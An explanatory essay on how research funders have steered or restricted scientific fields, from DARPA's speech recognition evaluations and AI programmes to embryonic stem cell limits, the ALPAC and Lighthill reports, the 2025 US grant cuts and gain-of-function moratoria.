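In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter attacking speech recognition as a field where researchers spent money and learned nothing. He wrote that its typical project was "an experience, not an experiment". Pierce had also chaired the committee whose ALPAC report ended most US funding for machine translation. According to Mark Liberman's obituary *Fred Jelinek* (2010), the letter did more damage than the report. Most US companies and academics either left speech recognition or limited themselves to small problems, such as recognising isolated words from one speaker.

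In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, the head of DARPA's computing office, started a Speech Understanding Research programme against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers argued for 1,000 words, on a restricted subject, from a limited number of people in a quiet room. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to fund it for another five.

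By the end of the programme, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system could recognise 1,011 words. It came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start, so researchers and DARPA's managers disagreed about whether the programme had succeeded. DARPA ended it without funding the second five years.

Vocabulary size was a poor target anyway. Recognising 1,000 words is easy if the permitted sentences allow only two possible words at each point. Frederick Jelinek, who led a competing group at IBM, measured difficulty by *perplexity*:

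perplexity = 2^*H*

Here *H* is the average uncertainty about the next word, in bits. If eight words are equally likely, *H* is 3 and the perplexity is 8. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, put the perplexity of DARPA's task at about 2, against 7 for the artificial sentences IBM was using. Jelinek was a competitor recalling this more than thirty years later. He also seems to have misremembered that the programme lasted six years and that DARPA declared it a success, so the exact figure may be wrong too.

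### Common data and public scores

DARPA returned to speech on a large scale in 1984, and this time its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests beforehand. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme there built around what people now call the *common task method*. The organisers choose a task and give every group the same recordings and transcripts for developing its system. They then run all the systems on new recordings and score them automatically. For speech, the usual score is the word error rate:

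word error rate = (wrong words + missed words + added words) / words actually spoken

A system that gets 12 words wrong, misses 5 and adds 3 in a 200-word passage has an error rate of 20/200, or 10 percent.

Wayne had to persuade people who still agreed with Pierce, and public scores made it hard to oversell results. Researchers complained that the constant testing was like going back to kindergarten. Some who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour.

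Shared evaluations changed research by making it easier to settle arguments about approach. If a statistical system beat one built on hand-written linguistic rules, everyone at the evaluation meeting saw it. The National Research Council reports that every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques. The evaluations also drew groups beyond DARPA's own contractors, including AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI. This is an unusually wide reach for a funder, because a grant call only changes the work of people who want the grant.

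Liberman adds that ready-made tasks and data made it easier for newcomers to enter. Steady small gains also gave DARPA a reason to keep paying for decades, even before any product had succeeded. That was a big advantage for a field whose previous programme had ended in an argument over its results.

It's harder to say how fast error rates fell, because the tasks kept changing. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) plots results of the annual evaluations from 1988 onwards. Researchers began with sentences read aloud from a 1,000-word vocabulary, then moved to vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words, news broadcasts and telephone conversations. Error rates fell on each task, then rose again when researchers moved to a harder one.

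Telephone speech was still difficult for computers to transcribe after two decades of evaluations. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft used a deep neural network to cut the error rate on one set of calls from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. The recordings came from a 2003 US government evaluation, so a company could still use the shared data to test a new method eight years later.

### IBM and faster computers

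Jelinek's group at IBM had been working on the statistical approach to speech recognition since 1972, so DARPA didn't invent it. IBM entered the field because it worried that computers would soon be fast enough for everything customers wanted, and speech recognition was likely to use a lot of computing power.

The group treated recognition as a problem of working backwards from a noisy signal. For a recording *A*, the system looks for the words *W* that maximise

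P(*A* given *W*) × P(*W*)

The first term is the chance that somebody saying those words would produce that sound. The second is the chance that somebody would say those words at all, which IBM estimated by counting how often each word followed the previous two in a large body of text. For the first term, IBM used *hidden Markov models*, which treat speech as the output of a series of states that the listener can't observe. These models came from government-sponsored cryptography research in the 1960s, according to Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*.

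IBM also has a good claim to having originated the evaluation method. Its researchers compared algorithms on fixed data before DARPA did, and Liberman traces part of DARPA's effort to Jelinek's attempts to share the cost of data with other groups. In 1987 Jelinek visited Wayne's superior at DARPA to argue for a large American collection of text. That visit led to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which has since distributed much of the field's data. IBM's researchers also taught their methods in courses in Italy, the United States and Austria between 1980 and 1986.

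The 1970s DARPA programme paid for one of the first systems to use hidden Markov models, Dragon, which James Baker built as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon. It was the programme's most lasting result. Jelinek also thought it clearly the best system in the programme, though most accounts give that place to Harpy. Baker ignored much of the programme's plan in building it. DARPA's advisers had recommended drawing on many sources of knowledge, from acoustics up to meaning, and many AI experts doubted that such a simple statistical model could represent the higher levels.

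Faster computers were another cause. When Baker and his wife Janet Baker worked at IBM in the late 1970s, their 1,000-word system needed about an hour to decode a sentence. In 1993 they judged that desktop machines would soon be fast enough for continuous speech. In 1997 their company released a product with a 23,000-word vocabulary, which no evaluation scheme could have made possible without faster machines.

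Rule-based and statistical systems both ran on the new machines, so computing power doesn't fully explain why researchers chose statistics. But statistical systems gained more from it, because they improved with more data and needed computing power to use that data. Huang, Baker and Reddy credit the combination of the statistical framework, computing power and data as the main driving force. Baker and Reddy are writing partly about their own work, but their explanation fits the timing better than DARPA's programme alone does.

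Statistical methods would probably have become dominant without DARPA, but later and perhaps mostly inside companies. DARPA got the whole field to compare results, which spread the most successful methods much faster. It did redirect the field, but mainly by making the change happen sooner.

### From speech to machine learning

The common task method spread from speech to text retrieval, translation and then much of AI. Few computational linguistics papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but a decade later few lacked one. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA's authority and money with making the method the norm, which helped AI move from hand-written logical rules to machine learning.

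The idea of shared benchmarks predates DARPA's programmes. Bill Highleyman outlined many of the principles in a 1959 doctoral thesis on handwriting recognition, and researchers in information retrieval had used shared test collections since the 1960s. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes two sources of early machine learning benchmarks. One was DARPA's speech research, which produced TIMIT, an influential set of recordings. The other was a public repository of datasets at the University of California, Irvine, which David Aha created as a graduate student.

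Interviews with language researchers in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) also suggest more than one cause. Older academics remembered "patient money" from DARPA that required no deliverables. One described Tether's attitude as "show me the metrics". Others thought the field had grown too large for people to judge research through personal contacts, so they needed numbers. A funder can more easily impose a measure on researchers who already need one.

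Benchmarks can also narrow a field. The National Research Council raised this worry about speech research in 1999, when everyone was adopting the same techniques. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises a similar argument that Koch and Peterson later made about machine learning. After deep learning took off around 2014, several older approaches faded quickly. Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks that rewarded accuracy, because more data and computing power can reliably improve deep learning's accuracy. If only a record score gets a paper into a leading venue, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

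Some of those approaches surely faded because they worked less well. But benchmark results can't show whether an approach will never work or just needs ten more years, and researchers who need publications will abandon it in either case. Neural networks themselves had been out of favour for years before they succeeded.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA's return to speech research in 1984 was a small part of a larger attempt to steer computing. Between 1983 and 1993 the agency spent an extra $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme. That is about $100 million a year, compared with $3 million a year for the speech programme of the 1970s, before adjusting for inflation.

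Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history, *Strategic computing*, describes DARPA's integrated plan to advance "an entire research front" by paying for better chips, new computer designs and AI software at the same time. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, lists the products DARPA hoped would win military support. The Army would get vehicles that drove themselves, the Navy would get software to help commanders run a battle, and Air Force pilots would get a computerised assistant.

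This is an ambitious way to steer a field because the parts depend on one another. A robotic vehicle needs vision software, which needs fast computers, which need better chips. If one part is late, the money spent on the others may produce very little. In speech research, by contrast, each group could improve its benchmark score without waiting for the others.

War on the Rocks refers to the programme's "eventual collapse". Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, judges the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature. "Mixed" seems fairer, because although DARPA did not get machine intelligence, the speech evaluations outlived the programme, and Carnegie Mellon used some of the vehicle money to develop early self-driving vans. With its billion dollars, DARPA moved researchers to the topics it chose but could not make those topics ready for the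 products it wanted, which is close to what Kuhn would have predicted.

The successful speech work was part of Strategic Computing, so the contrast with speech doesn't cleanly test small programmes against large ones. Speech differed in offering a task on which groups could make small, measurable gains with the machines available.

### Explanation and robustness

DARPA has since tried to steer machine learning toward two goals that matter for safety. Its Explainable AI (XAI) programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to produce systems that could explain their outputs to users while still performing well. Eleven teams built such systems, and another studied the psychology of explanation. Together they produced new methods, user studies and a public software toolkit.

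Papers on explaining AI systems rose steeply in the same years, and DARPA's acronym, XAI, became a common name for the field. It is hard to say how much of this growth came from DARPA redirecting research. Researchers had used the term "explainable artificial intelligence" since at least 2004, and LIME, one of the most popular explanation methods, came out in 2016, before the programme began. Deep learning was also spreading into medicine and finance, where people wanted reasons for decisions, and new European data protection rules added to the interest. Some of the growth must also have been relabelling, because a lot of earlier work on visualising and interpreting models fits under the new name.

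XAI funded some research on what happens inside neural networks. One MIT group used part of the money to identify which units in an image-generating network produced objects such as trees and doors. But much of the later research on the internal workings of language models developed at AI companies, for which DARPA's grants were a minor consideration.

The second programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), began in 2019 and dealt with *adversarial attacks*, in which someone makes small changes to an input so that a system misreads it. Intel and Georgia Tech led one of the teams. Other participants, including IBM, MITRE and Google, produced a testing platform called Armory, a set of photographs containing deceptive patches, and training materials. They also extended a software toolbox that IBM had released in 2018. Research on such attacks had grown rapidly since 2013,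 so GARD didn't start the interest in robustness. Its more plausible contribution was to improve how researchers test defences, many of which had failed soon after publication.

The common task method suited speech better than it suits either of these goals. People can agree on which words a speaker said, but a good explanation depends on who needs it and why. Robustness is hard to measure with a fixed test because attackers can respond to the defence, so a system that resists every attack in the test may fail against a new one. DARPA could fund work on both subjects, but it had no equivalent of the word error rate to attract researchers it wasn't paying.

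In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan recommended that DARPA lead a new programme on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA would work with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The plan set no budget or deadline. DARPA had already started related programmes, which therefore can't be credited to the plan. They include AI Quantified, on mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do, and SABER, on testing military AI against attack. The recommendation gives researchers no reason to change topic until DARPA funds the new programme.

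## What happens when funding is withdrawn or restricted

Funders use grant calls and DARPA programmes to try to draw researchers toward a topic. They can also try to push researchers away from one by refusing to pay for it. This costs the funder little, but the work may just move to another funder or country. The most carefully measured case is the US government's 2001 limit on funding for human embryonic stem cell research.

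### Embryonic stem cells after 2001

In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues isolated stem cells from human embryos. These cells can develop into any of the more than 200 cell types in the body, so biologists hoped to use them to treat disease and study early development. Congress had already barred federal funding for research that created or destroyed embryos, and Thomson relied on money from a biotechnology company, Geron.

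In August 2000 NIH announced that it would fund research on existing human embryonic stem cell lines, which are stocks of cells that laboratories keep growing. After George W. Bush won the presidential election, his administration put the grant applications on hold. In August 2001 Bush announced a compromise that let scientists use federal money to study lines that already existed, but not to create or study new ones. States, companies and private donors could still fund any of this research.

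This was the first federal money for the field, so it was a cut only compared with what scientists had come to expect. But mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved cell lines, which made them of little use for treatments.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how far the policy held back American research. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from an NIH report of June 2001 and counted the later papers that cited them. Anyone building on this work would almost have to cite at least one of the 16, so the count doesn't depend on which keywords researchers chose. The count would miss scientists who took an entirely new approach, and it can't show where people went if they left the field.

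The comparison group was 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off particular genes. RNA interference was also a 1998 American breakthrough in the same broad area of biology, and scientists thought it was about as important. Laboratories didn't use both methods, so the stem cell policy was unlikely to affect research on RNA interference.

Furman and colleagues compared American with foreign researchers, and stem cells with RNA interference, at the same time. In simplified form, the calculation is

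relative US output = (US growth ÷ foreign growth, for stem cells) ÷ (US growth ÷ foreign growth, for RNA interference)

Suppose American citations to the stem cell papers double while foreign ones quadruple, and citations to the RNA interference papers grow tenfold in both groups. Dividing the ratio of American to foreign growth for stem cells by the same ratio for RNA interference gives (2 ÷ 4) ÷ (10 ÷ 10), or 0.5, so American stem cell research is 50 percent below its expected level even though it has doubled. American research also grew during the real shortfall. American researchers wrote 442 papers citing the core stem cell work up to the end of 2001, and 1,604 over the next six years.

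After the policy, American output averaged 35 to 40 percent less than expected. Yearly estimates show when the gap opened and closed.

| Year | US output as a share of the expected level |
| --- | --- |
| 1999 | 64% |
| 2000 | 89% |
| 2001 | 49% |
| 2002 | 42% |
| 2003 | 40% |
| 2004 | 67% |
| 2005 | 74% |
| 2006 | 66% |
| 2007 | 79% |

A paper takes roughly six months to a year to appear, so a policy announced in August can't explain most of the decline in 2001. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the election may have discouraged researchers before anyone knew what the rules would be.

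The yearly figures are noisy. American output was apparently a third below the expected level in 1999, before anyone had announced a limit. The best estimate for 2007 was still a shortfall of about a fifth, although this was statistically indistinguishable from a full recovery.

Foreign researchers are also an imperfect comparison group, because any project that the policy sent abroad counts twice, once as an American loss and once as a foreign gain. The term in the model that should pick up a surge of stem cell research abroad was close to zero, but its margin of error included a doubling. The true American shortfall may therefore have been smaller than the estimates suggest.

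### How American researchers recovered

Output fell by about 33 percent on average at the 25 top-ranked US universities, compared with 46 percent at other American institutions. The top-ranked universities had almost fully recovered within a few years, while the others still had not by 2007.

Money probably explains the difference. Scientists who held federal grants could use private funds to work on newer stem cell lines only if they kept a physically separate laboratory for that work. Harvard could afford this. The stem cell institute it founded in 2004 had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and several Harvard professors ran two laboratories. State governments also promised money, but the first to hand any out was New Jersey in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

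Americans could also get around the policy by working with foreign colleagues. The number of papers written only by Americans fell the most. The number written with foreign colleagues fell in 2001, but the policy had no visible effect on it after that. Britain, Israel, Singapore and Sweden had permissive rules, so an American could work with a laboratory there on cells that were ineligible for federal funding at home.

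Furman and colleagues argue that scientists are most likely to get around a restriction when they consider the topic "hot", largely disagree with the reason for the policy, and may have other funders available. Stem cell research met all three conditions. Even so, the recovery took about three years and was mostly limited to scientists at rich universities or with foreign partners.

Some scientists surely switched to adult or animal stem cells, which the policy didn't touch, but the figures don't suggest a large move. Furman and colleagues thought such a move likely enough that they rejected research on those cells as their main comparison. If many Americans had switched, American output on those cells should have risen, and comparing it with embryonic research should have made the gap look bigger. Instead, the gap looked smaller, and it had vanished by 2004 to 2007. The American share of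 papers building on other stem cell research also began to fall in 2003.

### Machine translation after 1966

In two famous cases in computing, a long decline in funding followed an official report. In both, funders doubted that the research would work, whereas the objection to stem cell research was moral.

By 1964 the US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had been funding machine translation for about a decade. The group that coordinated their programmes set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce, who later criticised speech recognition. Hutchins (1996) recounts in *ALPAC* that the committee considered only the government's needs, mostly translation from Russian.

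In its 1966 report, the committee saw no prospect of useful machine translation soon and recommended funding translators' aids instead. It found no shortage of human translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. According to Nelson (1967), the committee was puzzled that anyone would spend large sums to mechanise a "small and already economically depressed industry". Readers needed about twice as long for unedited machine output as for a good human translation. Pierce separately urged support for computational linguistics.

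The committee put government spending at $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks machine translation research in the US received closer to $12 million to $13 million, because much of the military money probably paid for computer equipment.

American research on the subject was then neglected for at least ten years, and substantial government funding took about twenty years to return. Wayne State University continued its work until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. The Texas group restarted in 1978 with money from Siemens, a German company. Researchers in Europe and Japan kept making progress, so the US lost ground.

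Sponsors and scientists were already losing faith in machine translation before the ALPAC report, so the report does not explain the whole fall in funding. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Georgetown University's project, whose system the committee criticised, had received no funding since 1963. Two committee members were themselves former machine translation researchers who had become disillusioned. Without a comparison field, nobody can say how much further funding would have fallen if the report had not been published.

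The report probably did the most damage by persuading people outside the field. Hutchins writes that for years afterwards an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about". A scientist whose government grant ended would have had trouble finding another American funder who thought the subject worthwhile. Machine translation researchers disagreed with the verdict, but that gave them at most the third of the three conditions that helped stem cell researchers.

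### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research and published his report in 1973. Lighthill supported work on automation and on computer models of the brain, but was scathing about the research that was supposed to connect the two, including robotics. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) quotes his doubts about whether AI was a valid field.

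One reason the council wanted a review was a bitter dispute at Edinburgh, one of the main British AI centres. Donald Michie wanted to build intelligent robots, while Christopher Longuet-Higgins thought AI was useful mainly for understanding the mind. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) found that the council gave Lighthill early guidance on the direction of his supposedly independent report. If so, the report was partly a result of the council's doubts and can't be blamed entirely for what the council did next.

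*Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007) describes a decade-long "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics. Howe led the Edinburgh department for most of that decade. The department had only four academic staff by 1979, according to Williams (2024).

But many of the researchers who left the department continued doing research. Longuet-Higgins went to Sussex University, and Michie got a separate unit at Edinburgh. Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin joined the theory group in Edinburgh's computer science department. In his reply to Lighthill, Longuet-Higgins had coined the term "cognitive science" for research that used computers to understand the mind. A count of "AI" staff or papers would therefore exaggerate the decline.

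The small group of researchers who stayed at Edinburgh after the cut helped, very indirectly, to bring the money back. They worked mainly on automated reasoning, models of thinking and children's learning. One of them, David Warren, designed the Edinburgh version of the programming language Prolog, which strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation computing project. The British government responded to the Japanese project with its own Alvey programme in 1983, and Howe's department grew from 4 academic staff to 15.

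People who were there disagree about how far the damage spread. Bundy (2019), in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, blames the report for a drastic fall in AI funding worldwide. Howe thinks confidence fell less in the US. Howe's account seems more plausible, since DARPA kept paying for its first speech programme until 1976 and ended it for unrelated reasons. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by sidelining Michie, though he was not a neutral judge.

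### The US grant terminations of 2025

In 2025 the US government cancelled research grants on a much larger scale. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identified 2,291 active grants that NIH terminated. *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (CIDRAP, 2026) reports that NIH froze another 1,534 between February and August. The terminations removed $2.45 billion, or a little over $1 million per grant.

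The government was trying to steer research away from some subjects, but it is hard to say which topics lost most. *Characterization of Research Grant Terminations* (2025) studied an early set of cuts worth more than $1.8 billion. It could not sort the grants systematically by topic, but it found that the cuts fell disproportionately on NIH's institute for minority health. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* used a language model to sort cancelled and frozen grants from their abstracts, which may have introduced errors. Some of the grants were on education disparities. Another was on cells, and its abstract mentioned their "diversity". The administration had treated that word as a problem, but nobody knows why the government ended this grant.

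Cutting grants by vocabulary would also hit research that merely shares a word with the unwanted topic, and it would give other researchers a reason to reword their abstracts. Minoli Perera, who studies how ancestry affects responses to drugs, lost a grant after NIH cited categories related to diversity, equity and inclusion. Griffin (2026) reports that Perera disputes this description because she studies genomes, not racial categories.

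The government also tried to change which questions researchers studied within a topic. NPR (2025) reported an order for NIH to study the physical and mental health effects of gender transition while the administration was cutting other research on LGBTQ health. A count of grants on transgender health would not show this change.

The 2025 NIH grant cuts disproportionately affected early-career researchers and women. R&D World's *Women, early career scientists bore the brunt of 2025 NIH grant cuts* explains that doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and assistant professors often depend on a single grant. About 20 percent of the grants in the early set of terminations were for training, fellowships or career development. Losing new researchers affects a field's direction because they would have worked on the topic for the next thirty years. A senior professor with three grants can wait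 for a policy to change, but a postdoctoral researcher whose salary has stopped probably can't.

These counts show who lost money but not whether they changed subject, found another funder or left research. Surveys give some idea. CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest* describes a survey led from the University of California, San Diego, which contacted 1,918 investigators with terminated grants and received 941 replies. Griffin summarises a survey of nearly 1,000 NIH-funded researchers that the news site STAT published in March 2026. Some described closing laboratories, and others feared that their careers were over. Neither survey can give a reliable rate of departure, because people who have already left research are probably harder to reach and people with losses to report may be keener to answer.

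The effects will take longer to appear in publications. The American shortfall in stem cell research was deepest two years after the policy, and many researchers who lost grants in 2025 still had finished work to publish. Many who lost grants also appealed, and ProPublica reported several lawsuits against the cuts, so the number of terminations can't be taken as the number of projects that ended for good.

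### Investigations into ties with China

Research can also decline when the government makes scientists fear investigation, even if it leaves most of their funding in place. In 2018 NIH began investigating hundreds of scientists, largely for failing to disclose foreign support. By July 2021, 90 percent of the investigations involved money from China or activities there.

Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of U.S.-China tensions on science using the publication records of 102,000 US-based medical and life scientists. According to *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China published 1.9 percent less in 2019 and 2020 than those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. Citations to their papers fell by 7.1 percent.

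The losses also appeared among scientists without NIH funding, which suggests that fear spread beyond those whose grants were at risk. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed were reluctant to start or continue work with Chinese institutions. Some who felt they had to choose between American money and Chinese partners moved to other topics.

The pandemic makes the size of the effect uncertain, because COVID-19 may have interrupted work with China earlier or more severely than work with countries such as Germany. But joint projects take years to produce papers, so data that stop in 2020 could miss much of the damage.

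Little of the lost work seems to have moved elsewhere. The scientists did not make up for the lost papers by collaborating more at home or with other countries. In the fields most affected, both the US and China published less relative to the rest of the world, so Chinese laboratories did not simply take over the American share. A collaboration may depend on one partner's equipment and the other's students, and neither partner can easily replace what the other provided.

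### When other funders step in

A restriction is most likely to move research elsewhere when other funders disagree with the reason for it. Donors who had no moral objection to using embryos could see Bush's policy as a chance to pay for promising work that the government would not fund. ALPAC and Lighthill argued that the money would be wasted, which other funders could easily believe, and those who did had no reason to step in. Much of the machine translation research that survived was in places where people had different needs or judged its prospects differently.

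The effect also depends on how much money is withdrawn. Federal spending on human embryonic stem cell research was about $24 million in 2005, and private funding seems to have roughly matched public funding in the years after the policy. The NIH terminations of 2025 removed about a hundred times the 2005 federal figure, although that total covers several years of grants. Foundations and universities could rescue some of those projects, but hardly all of them. They will probably favour well-known scientists at rich institutions, as they did with stem cells, so a topic could keep its leading laboratories but lose most of its newcomers.

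Whether displacement counts as a failure depends on what the funder wanted. Bush's policy kept federal money away from new cell lines, so it worked in that narrow sense even when Harvard studied them with private money. The same kind of rule would be much less effective for a government that wants to prevent dangerous experiments from happening anywhere.

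## Moratoria on gain-of-function research

*Gain-of-function research* gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Virologists do it partly to help prevent epidemics by learning which natural changes in a virus would be dangerous. Critics fear that a laboratory accident could start an epidemic. Moving such experiments to private laboratories, as happened with some stem cell research, would not reduce that danger. Since 2012 scientists have tried a voluntary pause, and the US government has tried a funding pause, case-by-case review and a ban on federal funding.

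### The voluntary pause of 2012

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but more than half of the people known to have caught it had died. A US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave the details of the experiments out of the published papers. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days so that governments could discuss them. Molecular biologists had similarly paused some recombinant DNA work in 1974.

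The pause lasted about a year. It covered one kind of experiment on one virus, so the laboratories could continue the rest of their flu research. The existing results were still published during the pause. The advisory board changed its mind after seeing revised versions of the two papers, and both had appeared by June 2012. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over, except in countries that had not yet set conditions for the work, which then included the US.

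There is little sign that the pause changed what these virologists wanted to study. In 2013 NIH's peer reviewers judged two new projects on how bird flu spreads to be scientifically worthwhile, and NIH funded them, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the preparedness office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Researchers who expect a halt to end within months have little reason to change topic.

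### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories had several safety lapses. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up on the NIH campus. That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or easier for mammals to catch through the air. It asked researchers already receiving federal money for such experiments to stop voluntarily.

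The pause initially stopped 21 projects. Over the next three years NIH exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, as Donald McNeil reported in The New York Times when the pause ended in December 2017. That left 11 projects stopped at an agency with tens of thousands of grants. Some of the exempted researchers were trying to develop animals for testing MERS treatments, work that most supporters of the pause had not been worried about.

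Some of the 11 projects did not stop entirely. The two bird flu projects from 2013 kept their grants, and the money went to other research within the same awards. This was redirection, since the scientists did different experiments with the same funds. It disrupted them little, because they kept their laboratories and staff and could stay close to their old subject. But it ended in 2019, when the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that paid for both projects, released money for the original experiments.

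### Four reviews under P3CO

When NIH lifted the pause, HHS replaced it with a review system called P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". A *potential pandemic pathogen* was one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to make many of them seriously ill or kill them. If NIH staff thought a proposal would probably create an enhanced version of such a pathogen, they sent it to a group of HHS officials, who weighed the risks against the benefits and considered whether researchers could answer the same question with a safer method. Developing vaccines and collecting natural viruses for surveillance did not count as enhancement.

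The group reviewed only four projects while the framework was active, as ASPR's page records.

| Year of referral | Verdict on the enhancement work | What NIH funded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Acceptable with changes | The project |
| 2018 | Acceptable with changes | The project |
| 2019 | Not acceptable as proposed | The rest of the project |
| 2024 | Not acceptable as proposed | Nothing |

The two approved projects were the ones whose funding had gone to other work during the pause. The reviewers concluded that no safer method would have been equally effective for either project. They did not approve work automatically, but they allowed research in the field to continue.

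There may have been so few reviews because very few scientists wanted to do such experiments, because many expected a long review and a public fight and so didn't propose them, or because NIH staff failed to refer projects that they should have. The number of reviews is consistent with all three explanations, and nobody has a count of the proposals that scientists never wrote.

Critics favour the last explanation. Reason (2025) describes their long-standing complaint that the rules of 2014, 2017 and 2024 failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments. Their main example is NIH's grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology on bat coronaviruses. NIH decided that the research fell outside the rules because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people. It still required EcoHealth to report any unexpectedly large increase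 in viral growth, and in 2021 it told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly. Whether or not NIH applied its definition correctly, it was both funding the research and deciding whether the research needed outside review.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024, and universities spent a year preparing for it. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until they had replaced the policy. The order gave them 120 days to replace it, but they took 441 days.

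NIH put the order into practice in June 2025. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would end support for gain-of-function projects covered by the order in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. NIH also required everyone with an NIH award to check their research against the order's definition.

NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them involving tuberculosis, according to a 2026 report in *Science* that Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) carries in Chinese translation. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually consider it a likely cause of a sudden pandemic. The order probably covered this work because its definition includes making a pathogen resistant to useful treatments, and drug resistance is a central problem in tuberculosis research. Some of the other suspended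 projects studied the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses and didn't use pathogens directly. NIH has since paused at least a few more studies.

The 2025 suspension stopped 40 projects, nearly twice as many as the 2014 pause did at first. But if half of them were on tuberculosis and several more were on antibodies, the number that could plausibly have produced a pandemic virus may have been no higher than in 2014.

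The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, turned the suspension into a lasting ban on federal funding. It covers research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven results, if the result "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The seven results are:

- making a biological agent more harmful
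- undermining immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

A footnote extends the first of these to *mirror organisms*, hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules.

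Research that only might lead to one of these results is "potential" gain-of-function research. The government can still fund it, but only after a new independent body has reviewed it and advised the funding agency. The review should normally take no more than 90 days. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that agencies would no longer be able to evaluate their own work.

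CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November 2026 as the date for implementing the policy. The policy gives agencies two different deadlines for issuing their guidance, 120 days in one passage and 180 in another. Counting from 20 July, these fall on 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027. The November date seems to have passed without the new system starting. In early December, ASPR was still promising details of the review body "at a later date" on its page, and NIH had apparently published no guidance.

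The restricted research has not resumed during the delay. NIH told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, that every project it had flagged would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. The executive order's suspension also remains in force until the guidance and the review body exist. Projects that NIH suspended in mid-2025 have therefore waited well over a year for a decision on whether the ban applies to them, and some may have nobody left to restart them.

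### What counts as gain of function

The term "gain of function" is a poor indicator of danger because it describes much of ordinary microbiology. For example, one old way to make a vaccine is to grow a virus in animal cells. The virus gains function in those cells as it adapts to them, but it becomes weaker in people.

Caroline Schuerger and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to measure the field in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (2023). They surveyed about 7,000 papers using machine learning and expert review. They included loss-of-function research because scientists often use it together with gain-of-function research, and noted that both had contributed to vaccines and gene therapy. Only a subset of such research involves highly virulent pathogens that could spread widely among people.

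Counting gain-of-function papers by keyword would be a very misleading way to measure a moratorium's effect, because a rule that stopped every dangerous experiment might barely change the count.

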